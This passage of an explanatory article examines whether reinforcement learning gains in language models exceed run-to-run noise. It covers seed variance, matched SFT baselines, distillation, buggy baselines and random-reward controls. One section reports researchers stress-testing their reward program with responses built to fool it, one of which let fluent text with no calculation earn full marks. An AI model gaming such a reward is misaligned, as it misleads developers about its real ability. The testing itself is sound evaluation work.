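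Verma warns that σ has to be the spread between independent training runs, not the fluctuation between checkpoints within a run or the margin of error that comes from the number of questions. Verma once concluded from a single seed that training a model compressed to 4-bit numbers matched the quality of ordinary training, but retracted the claim when it didn't hold up under this calculation.

Reducing σ can take less compute than adding runs, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. The 4-bit runs varied about a third as much as the ordinary ones, which cut the number needed for one comparison from 56 to about seven.

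Better evaluation can also reduce the number of runs needed, because the measured spread between runs includes the noise from sampling answers. In the 30-question example, the variation from training alone has a standard deviation of 2 points. With one answer per question, the measured standard deviation is √(2.0² + 5.3²), or 5.7 points, and detecting a 3-point gain takes 57 runs per method. With 64 answers per question, it falls to 2.1 points, and eight runs per method are enough. Extra evaluation can't remove the remaining variation from training.

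### An SFT run repeated with three seeds

Reinforcement learning might be noisier than SFT, because early random differences affect the policy's later training data. Hochlehnert and colleagues also cite older papers in which reinforcement learning results change with the seed. Some of those researchers considered reliable comparisons prohibitively expensive.

But SFT can be very noisy too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model on 59,107 examples of reasoning in Greek. They used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters unchanged. After weeks of comparing datasets and recipes, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting values of the added matrices and the order of the examples.

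| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The three models' scores span 7.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. All three answered the same questions and always picked their most likely next token, so the spread came from training. The usual margin of error for a test of this size, 3.4 points, accounts only for variation from the choice of questions.

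The low run did badly partly because of its answer format. It omitted the requested final line from 41% of its answers, and the scoring program looks for that line first. Some of the 7.7 points may therefore reflect formatting more than reasoning.

Nearly every effect the pair had been interpreting was smaller than this spread, and the new runs overturned five conclusions they had written down. They calculated that to have a 90% chance of detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, they would have needed about 11 runs per method, and about 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. They didn't have the resources for either. One accuracy effect did survive, a difference of 6.9 points between two kinds of recipe, because 15 separately trained models supported it.

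Other measurements varied little with the seed. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning was typically 132, 148 and 152 words long. A training run can therefore support a claim about behaviour even when it is too noisy to support one about accuracy.

### Why published deviations differ

Published figures for noise range from a fraction of a point to more than 5 points, partly because they measure different things.

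| Source | Training | What changed | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Both | Sampled answers only | Standard deviation mostly 3 to 7 |
| Verma | RL | Training run | Standard deviation about 5 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT | Training run | Standard deviation 4.4 |
| Khatri and colleagues | RL | Training run | Estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 either way |

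Noise depends heavily on the size of the test. Khatri and colleagues scored 16,000 responses at each measurement, so sampling answers added little noise to their figure. Averaging over many benchmarks also reduces the spread, provided that chance doesn't shift a run's scores in the same direction on all of them. For example, a model that sometimes gets the answer format wrong will lose points on every benchmark.

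Estimates of σ from a few runs are very uncertain. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it. For the Greek experiment, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. If three runs give a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true value could be about 3.1, and detecting a 2-point gain would then take about 39 runs per method instead of the one run calculated from the measured value.

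That interval also assumes scores follow a normal distribution. Two of the Greek runs scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than steady variation between runs. If one run in three fails like this, two good runs would make the method look very stable.

The SFT runs varied about as much as Verma's reinforcement learning runs and apparently more than those of Khatri and colleagues, so these figures don't support the premise that reinforcement learning is noisier than SFT. They don't show that SFT is noisier either, because the models, tests and training methods all differ. A fair comparison would train the same starting model several times with each method and score every run on the same large test. The premise remains plausible, but the Greek experiment gives developers who repeat their reinforcement learning runs good reason to doubt a single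 SFT run too.

### Recent results measured against the noise

Some reinforcement learning gains are clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent by reinforcement learning on each of eight task sources, keeping everything else the same. Its average score on three benchmarks of coding and computer tasks ended between 14.1% and 21.7%, depending on the source. That range is 7.6 points, and they put the variation between repeated runs at 2.0 points.

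The range is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 2.0 is a standard deviation, eight equally good sources would still produce a range of about 5.7 points on average. The gain from the best source is stronger evidence. Training on short Python problems with automatic tests raised the average by 6.6 points over the starting model, which had already been through SFT and scored 15.1%. Picking the highest-scoring of eight equivalent runs would account for only about 2.8 of those points. The other seven sources changed the score by between −1.0 and +2.3 points, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

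*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods, VEP-RL and DAPO, on questions about images. VEP-RL, which the paper introduces, adjusts GRPO's advantages according to which parts of the image the model attended to in its correct and incorrect rollouts. On Qwen3.5-9B, VEP-RL averaged 87.88% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 84.64% for DAPO, and scored higher on all 14.

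The difference between one pair of runs could still be luck, but Xiao and colleagues also trained two other models with both methods. The advantage over DAPO was 3.66, 3.27 and 3.24 points on the three models. If the average score typically varied by several points from run to run, three separate comparisons would be unlikely to agree so closely. They also repeated both methods on Qwen3.5-9B with three training seeds, which is the right kind of repetition for a claim about a method.

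The evidence is weaker on three benchmarks less similar to the training data, where VEP-RL scored 1.27 points above the untrained Qwen3.5-9B and ordinary GRPO scored 1.72 points below it. Confirming differences this small would require a very small σ or many more runs.

Some methods have their clearest effect on something other than accuracy. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a variant of GRPO designed to shorten responses without losing accuracy. It generates 16 rollouts per prompt and trains on eight, favouring short correct ones and long wrong ones. Across five models and five benchmarks, it was more accurate than standard GRPO in 12 of the 25 comparisons, less accurate in ten and tied in three, which is about what two equally accurate methods would produce.

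Responses were shorter in all 25, by 12% to 68%, and that consistency makes the effect on length convincing. Chen and colleagues attribute the small drops in accuracy on the hardest benchmarks to ordinary randomness in training. That is reasonable, but the same randomness could also hide a real loss of a point or two.

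## Was it the reinforcement learning? Matched comparisons and controls

Even a gain far larger than the noise may have little to do with the reward. A reinforcement learning run also gives the model more computation and usually new prompts, and it may let the model write longer answers or learn from a stronger model. To attribute a gain to the reward, a researcher needs a second run that differs only in the reward.

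### What has to be equal

| Factor | How it can produce a gain by itself |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One model had better training before the comparison began |
| Prompts | New problems can help under any training method |
| Source of the answers | Text from a stronger model passes on some of its ability |
| Computation | More sampling or more updates may help under any objective |
| Response length | A higher limit lets the model finish more problems |
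| Tuning | One method gets dozens of trial settings and the other gets one |
| Software and scoring | An error affects only one side |

The limit on response length can matter a great deal. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, compares two versions of a model trained by reinforcement learning without SFT. It gives a higher limit, 16,000 tokens instead of 12,000, as one of the main reasons the later version did better.

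Reinforcement learning and SFT are hard to match on compute because they use it for different things. Reinforcement learning uses compute to sample answers from the model being trained. SFT on a teacher's answers avoids that sampling, but training the teacher and generating its answers also took compute, and it isn't obvious how much of that should count toward the student's total.

Matching the number of sampled responses doesn't necessarily match the training tokens or updates, even when the model writes its own SFT examples. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, gave GRPO and SFT the same 100 easy prompts and 19,200 sampled responses each. The starting model wrote all of SFT's responses in advance, while GRPO sampled from the current model at every step. SFT trained several times on its 13,834 usable correct responses, for a total of 47.2 million tokens and 6,920 updates. GRPO used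 each of its responses once, for 12.4 million tokens and 300 updates. On a set of mixed difficulty, GRPO trained on more tokens than SFT. Researchers have to decide which quantity matters and report the others.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

The supervised method closest to RLVR is rejection sampling with the same model, prompts and checker, where developers run SFT on the model's own answers that pass. They can do this once or repeat it with fresh samples from the updated model.

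Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that GRPO is little more than the repeated version. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO only raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with weights that depend on how many of each the group contains. They replaced those weights with a constant 0.5 and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and Countdown.

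The results were close to GRPO's. On GSM8K, the smaller model went from 0.6% to about 65% and the larger one from 22.7% to about 85%. Training on correct answers alone did about as well. On Countdown, the ranking of the methods varied with model size, but the 95% intervals for the larger model overlapped.

GSM8K was a poor test of the difference, though. Training only on wrong answers, by making them less likely, also matched the other methods there, although it did much worse on Countdown. The model's starting score of 0.6% suggests that it mostly failed to present its answers properly, which almost any training may fix. Each experiment also used only two seeds.

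Calling the repeated method "supervised" is a more basic problem, because it samples from the current model at every step, and the version closest to GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely. That version is nearly REINFORCE with a different baseline. The experiment is decent evidence that GRPO's particular weights add little on these tasks, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without live sampling and feedback.

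Chaudhry's experiment removed the live sampling, and GRPO clearly outperformed SFT. The task was synthetic. For example, the model might have to take the integers from 1 to 50, keep the multiples of three, double them and find the median. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 67.3% before training. Chaudhry tried 27 configurations for SFT and did not tune GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline can't easily explain the result. The scores are averages over three training seeds.

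| Training | Easy prompts | Mixed prompts | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on own correct answers, one round | 65.9% | 69.6% | 66.9% |
| SFT on own correct answers, three rounds | – | – | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 74.3% | 78.8% | 77.8% |

GRPO leads SFT by 10.9 points on the curated prompts, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.1. The GRPO models wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often. Even if every truncated SFT answer counted as correct and every truncated GRPO answer as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

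GRPO learns only from prompts with mixed results, and the curated set tested whether this automatic selection explains its advantage. Chaudhry kept only the 73 mixed prompts that the starting model had solved between one and seven times out of eight, and predicted before training that SFT on them would recover most of GRPO's lead. SFT recovered none of it and scored 2.7 points lower than on the full mixed set. That drop is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which a score could change when Chaudhry repeated an evaluation on another machine.

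A more likely reason is that a single round of sampling yields few correct answers to hard problems. Of the 7,961 answers kept for SFT from the mixed set, only 595 were for hard prompts. GRPO training on that set raised the score on hard test problems from 29.0% to 58.0%, while none of the one-round SFT groups averaged above 29.7%.

Three rounds of sampling closed 3.2 points of the gap. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's 300 refreshes of the sampler, its use of wrong answers, or both. A run that sampled from the current model as it trained but ignored wrong answers would separate the two effects. Samineni and colleagues did such a run on different tasks, and it roughly matched GRPO. The two studies therefore conflict less than their headline claims imply. Together they suggest that fresh samples matter a lot, although Chaudhry's evidence comes from one synthetic task and one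 model.

### Learning from a teacher

When the SFT examples come from a stronger model, a comparison with reinforcement learning changes both the objective and the author of the text. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and a teacher scores every token, helps to separate them, because no program checks the answer. The score for a token is

ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

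If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is +1.10. If the teacher gives it only 0.05, the score is −1.39.

*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 72.5 on the same six mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4 |
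| SFT on the teacher's answers | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 54.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 56.1 |
| GRPO and on-policy distillation together | 56.8 |

Much of GRPO's 3.1-point advantage over SFT may come from training on the student's own text rather than from the correctness reward, because on-policy distillation did at least as well without that reward. The 1.5-point difference between GRPO and distillation is small relative to how much repeated training runs can vary. The result does not show that rewards are unnecessary, because the teacher was itself trained with them.

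Scores on individual benchmarks also changed after SFT, even though the average stayed flat. The 2024 AIME score rose by 2.7 points and the Minerva score fell by 4.8.

### Bugs in the supervised baseline

In 2025 and 2026, several papers proposed "mixed-policy" methods, which combine training on a teacher's solutions with reinforcement learning in one stage. They reported better results than the usual SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to faulty SFT baselines.

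The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, a program often splits a batch into pieces, adds up their gradients and makes one update. When developers moved the optimiser to the computer's main processor, DeepSpeed passed it only the gradient from the first piece. With eight pieces, the model would learn from an eighth of its data. The bug dated from September 2024.

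The OpenRLHF training software had a smaller bug in how it averaged the loss. It averaged within each piece and then averaged the results, so if one piece had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each token in the short piece counted nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times in each condition. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

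| SFT software | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Independent implementation | 53.8 |

The mixed-policy methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the baseline. On six mathematics benchmarks, correctly implemented SFT followed by GRPO averaged 57.0, while the best published mixed-policy method averaged 53.2. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5, respectively.

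Baselines can be weak because of poor settings as well as bugs. SRFT, the method that scored 53.2, used a tenfold lower learning rate for its SFT baseline. With better settings, the baseline rose by 5.5 points on a slightly different set of benchmarks, and SRFT's lead over SFT alone shrank from 7.6 points to 2.1.

This correction doesn't count against reinforcement learning itself. GRPO raised the correctly trained SFT model from 52.2 to 57.0, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 over three complete repetitions. At a higher learning rate, 50 GRPO steps reached 55.6. But no run used GRPO's extra computation for more SFT, so the 4.8-point gain measures the effect of adding a training stage and doesn't show whether reinforcement learning is better than an alternative that uses the same computation.

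Some of the apparent transfer is also doubtful. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the score rose from 24.6% after SFT to 40.6% after GRPO. Random guessing would score 25%, so the SFT model may have been failing to finish or to present its answers.

Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five mixed-policy methods, once each, and relied on published scores for the others. They also didn't test whether a mixed-policy stage would help after correct SFT. Still, the episode casts doubt on the idea that supervised training is easy to check. The loss in the faulty runs settled at the wrong level, but a developer would notice only by comparing it with a correct run.

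### Transfer and forgetting

Researchers often report that reinforcement learning on one subject preserves a model's other abilities better than SFT does. Cheng and colleagues found partial support for this when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics with each method and tested them on other subjects. SFT made Gemma worse on all of them. It also caused broad forgetting in Qwen, with some gains on knowledge and planning.

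Reinforcement learning did less damage, but its effects were hard to predict. Training on the same mathematics problems changed Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on many other tasks. Adding coding problems improved Qwen's coding, but not its performance on every other task. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen did better after SFT than after reinforcement learning.

The two recipes differed in much more than their objectives. The SFT examples came from Qwen3-32B, whereas in reinforcement learning each model generated its own responses. GRPO sampled about 1.6 million responses, while SFT processed about 60,000 examples, counting repeats, at 50 times GRPO's learning rate. The choice of teacher probably mattered too. Cheng and colleagues think Gemma forgot more because a Qwen teacher's style of reasoning suited it less.

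They also analyse a simplified model in which a response consists of a strategy and then an answer. Suppose a base model uses strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only A and B work on the training problems. Reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty removes C but keeps A and B in their original 2:1 ratio, at 67% and 33%. SFT on responses from a teacher that always uses B moves all the probability to B. If the models keep these preferences on a new task where only A works, the RL model succeeds 67% of the time and the SFT model never does. Both models fail on a task that needs C, because training has removed that strategy.

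In this account, the teacher's narrow choice of strategies causes the extra harm. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study that identified training on the model's own current responses as a major reason why models forget less with reinforcement learning. They did not test that idea by running SFT on each model's own correct answers.

### Targets set before training

Kirouane and Petrocheilos had found that their Greek SFT runs varied by 7.7 points when only the seed changed. They designed their reinforcement learning experiment to test what caused any change in performance. They trained four versions of one SFT model with GRPO, using the same 2,000 prompts, seed, data order and hardware. Only the reward differed, and one version got random rewards.

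The SFT model had three defects that a program could measure. It left out the requested final line in 24.1% of its answers, it put the answer in its reasoning in 3.5%, and it often ignored an instruction to reason in English about a Greek question. Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote down what would count as success:

- The final line had to be missing from fewer than 10% of answers.
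- At most 1.5% of answers could appear in the reasoning.
- The model had to follow the English instruction at least 60% of the time, up from 44.8%.
- No improvement would count if the model reasoned in Greek on fewer than 97% of ordinary Greek questions.
- They would withdraw any result that the random-reward version matched.

Before any training, they also tested their own reward program with 28 kinds of response designed to fool it. The tests exposed three flaws, one of which let fluent Greek text with no calculation earn full marks.

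| Model | Final line missing | Answer in the reasoning | Follows the English instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% | 73.7% |
| Random reward | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% | 74.0% |
| Correctness, format and finishing in time | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus matching the question's language | 5.6% | 0.0% | 45.9% | 77.2% |
| The same, plus following language instructions | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% | 77.0% |

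Both formatting measures easily reached their targets, and the random-reward version barely changed. Instruction compliance rose by 9.1 points, about four standard errors for a test of 1,000 questions, but stayed well below its 60% target. Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore say that the behaviour responds to reward, but don't call it trainable. They make no claim about the rise in accuracy, because it is smaller than the variation between their SFT seeds. Without rules written in advance, they could easily have presented all of these changes as successes.

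Retesting the starting model also revealed a mistake, because the final line was missing from only 1.1% of answers instead of 24%. The testing software had switched off the model's reasoning by default, without warning, and the results had looked normal.

The main weakness is that each reward had only one training run. This matters less for the missing final lines, because three runs with different but overlapping rewards all reduced them to between 2.5% and 5.6%. The design also can't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because it had no comparison run with further SFT. For another model in the same project, adding a small set of formatting examples to the SFT data had cut missing final lines from 70% to 26%.

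### How much a random-reward control can show

A random-reward run uses the same prompts, sampling and updates as the real run, but its rewards carry no information about which answers are good. If the model improves as much as it does in the real run, the researcher can't attribute the real run's gain to that information. If the model doesn't improve, there is stronger evidence that the information mattered, though how strong depends on the starting model and the number of runs.

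Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that the results of these controls can vary widely between runs. They took two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training had moved to more selective data. They trained both on identical responses and random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier version never finished above 9.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. The later one started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain was 4.5 points. A researcher who ran the control once on the later version could therefore have seen a large gain or almost none.

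The prompts mattered too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an even later version on random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed that instruction, no measurement exceeded 23%. A control is therefore informative only for the model and prompts it used, and it needs several seeds if random rewards can change the model this much.

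Random rewards can make a model worse, so using them as the control can overstate the benefit of correct rewards. In Chaudhry's experiment, random rewards lowered the score from 67.3% to 47.7%, while correct rewards with the same seed raised it to 78.7%. The score with correct rewards was 31.0 points above the control's but only 11.4 points above the starting model's. Reporting both differences avoids overstating the gain.

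Chaudhry's other control rewarded any response that finished and stated a final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy fell to 63.7% when the model always picked its most likely next token. But with ordinary random sampling, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than half the improvement from rewarding correct answers. A format-only control can reveal an effect that a random-reward control misses, although Chaudhry ran each control only once.

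### A minimum standard and its cost

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for anyone who reports a gain from RLVR:

- Test the starting and trained models with the same number of attempts and the same settings. Show how accuracy changes with the number of attempts, and report the spread over at least three seeds.
- Alongside accuracy, report how many questions each model left unanswered, the accuracy on questions that both attempted, and the calibration. If a language model grades the answers, repeat the grading with different prompts.
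- Check every benchmark for contamination, and include at least one that shows no sign of it.

Much of this takes little compute. Counting unanswered questions requires no new responses, and showing a model partial versions of 500 questions at three lengths takes 1,500 short completions.

Repeated sampling takes more compute. Giving two models 64 attempts at each of 500 problems, with three evaluation seeds, takes 192,000 responses. That is ten times as many as Chaudhry sampled for a whole GRPO run, but about 12% of what Cheng and colleagues sampled for one of theirs. The requirement is therefore hardest for small academic projects to meet, and they could reasonably use fewer attempts when their claim is only about single-attempt accuracy.

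The standard specifies three seeds, but not whether they should be evaluations of one model or separate training runs, which take much more compute. Each version in the Greek experiment took about 78 GPU-hours, so three runs of all four would take roughly 940. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, two repetitions would add another 200,000, and few developers would do that. Repeating the comparison at a smaller scale is more realistic, though the variation between runs may differ at full size.

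Tu and colleagues accept the extra effort as necessary for trustworthy measurements, which is hard to dispute for the less demanding items. But their standard mainly establishes that one model is better than another. A paper could meet every requirement and still compare its method with an SFT model weakened by the DeepSpeed bug. To show that reinforcement learning caused the gain, a paper also needs an SFT run on the same prompts, tuned as much as the reinforcement learning run, and a control with an uninformative reward. These are additional training runs, so they can easily take more compute than the rest of the list.
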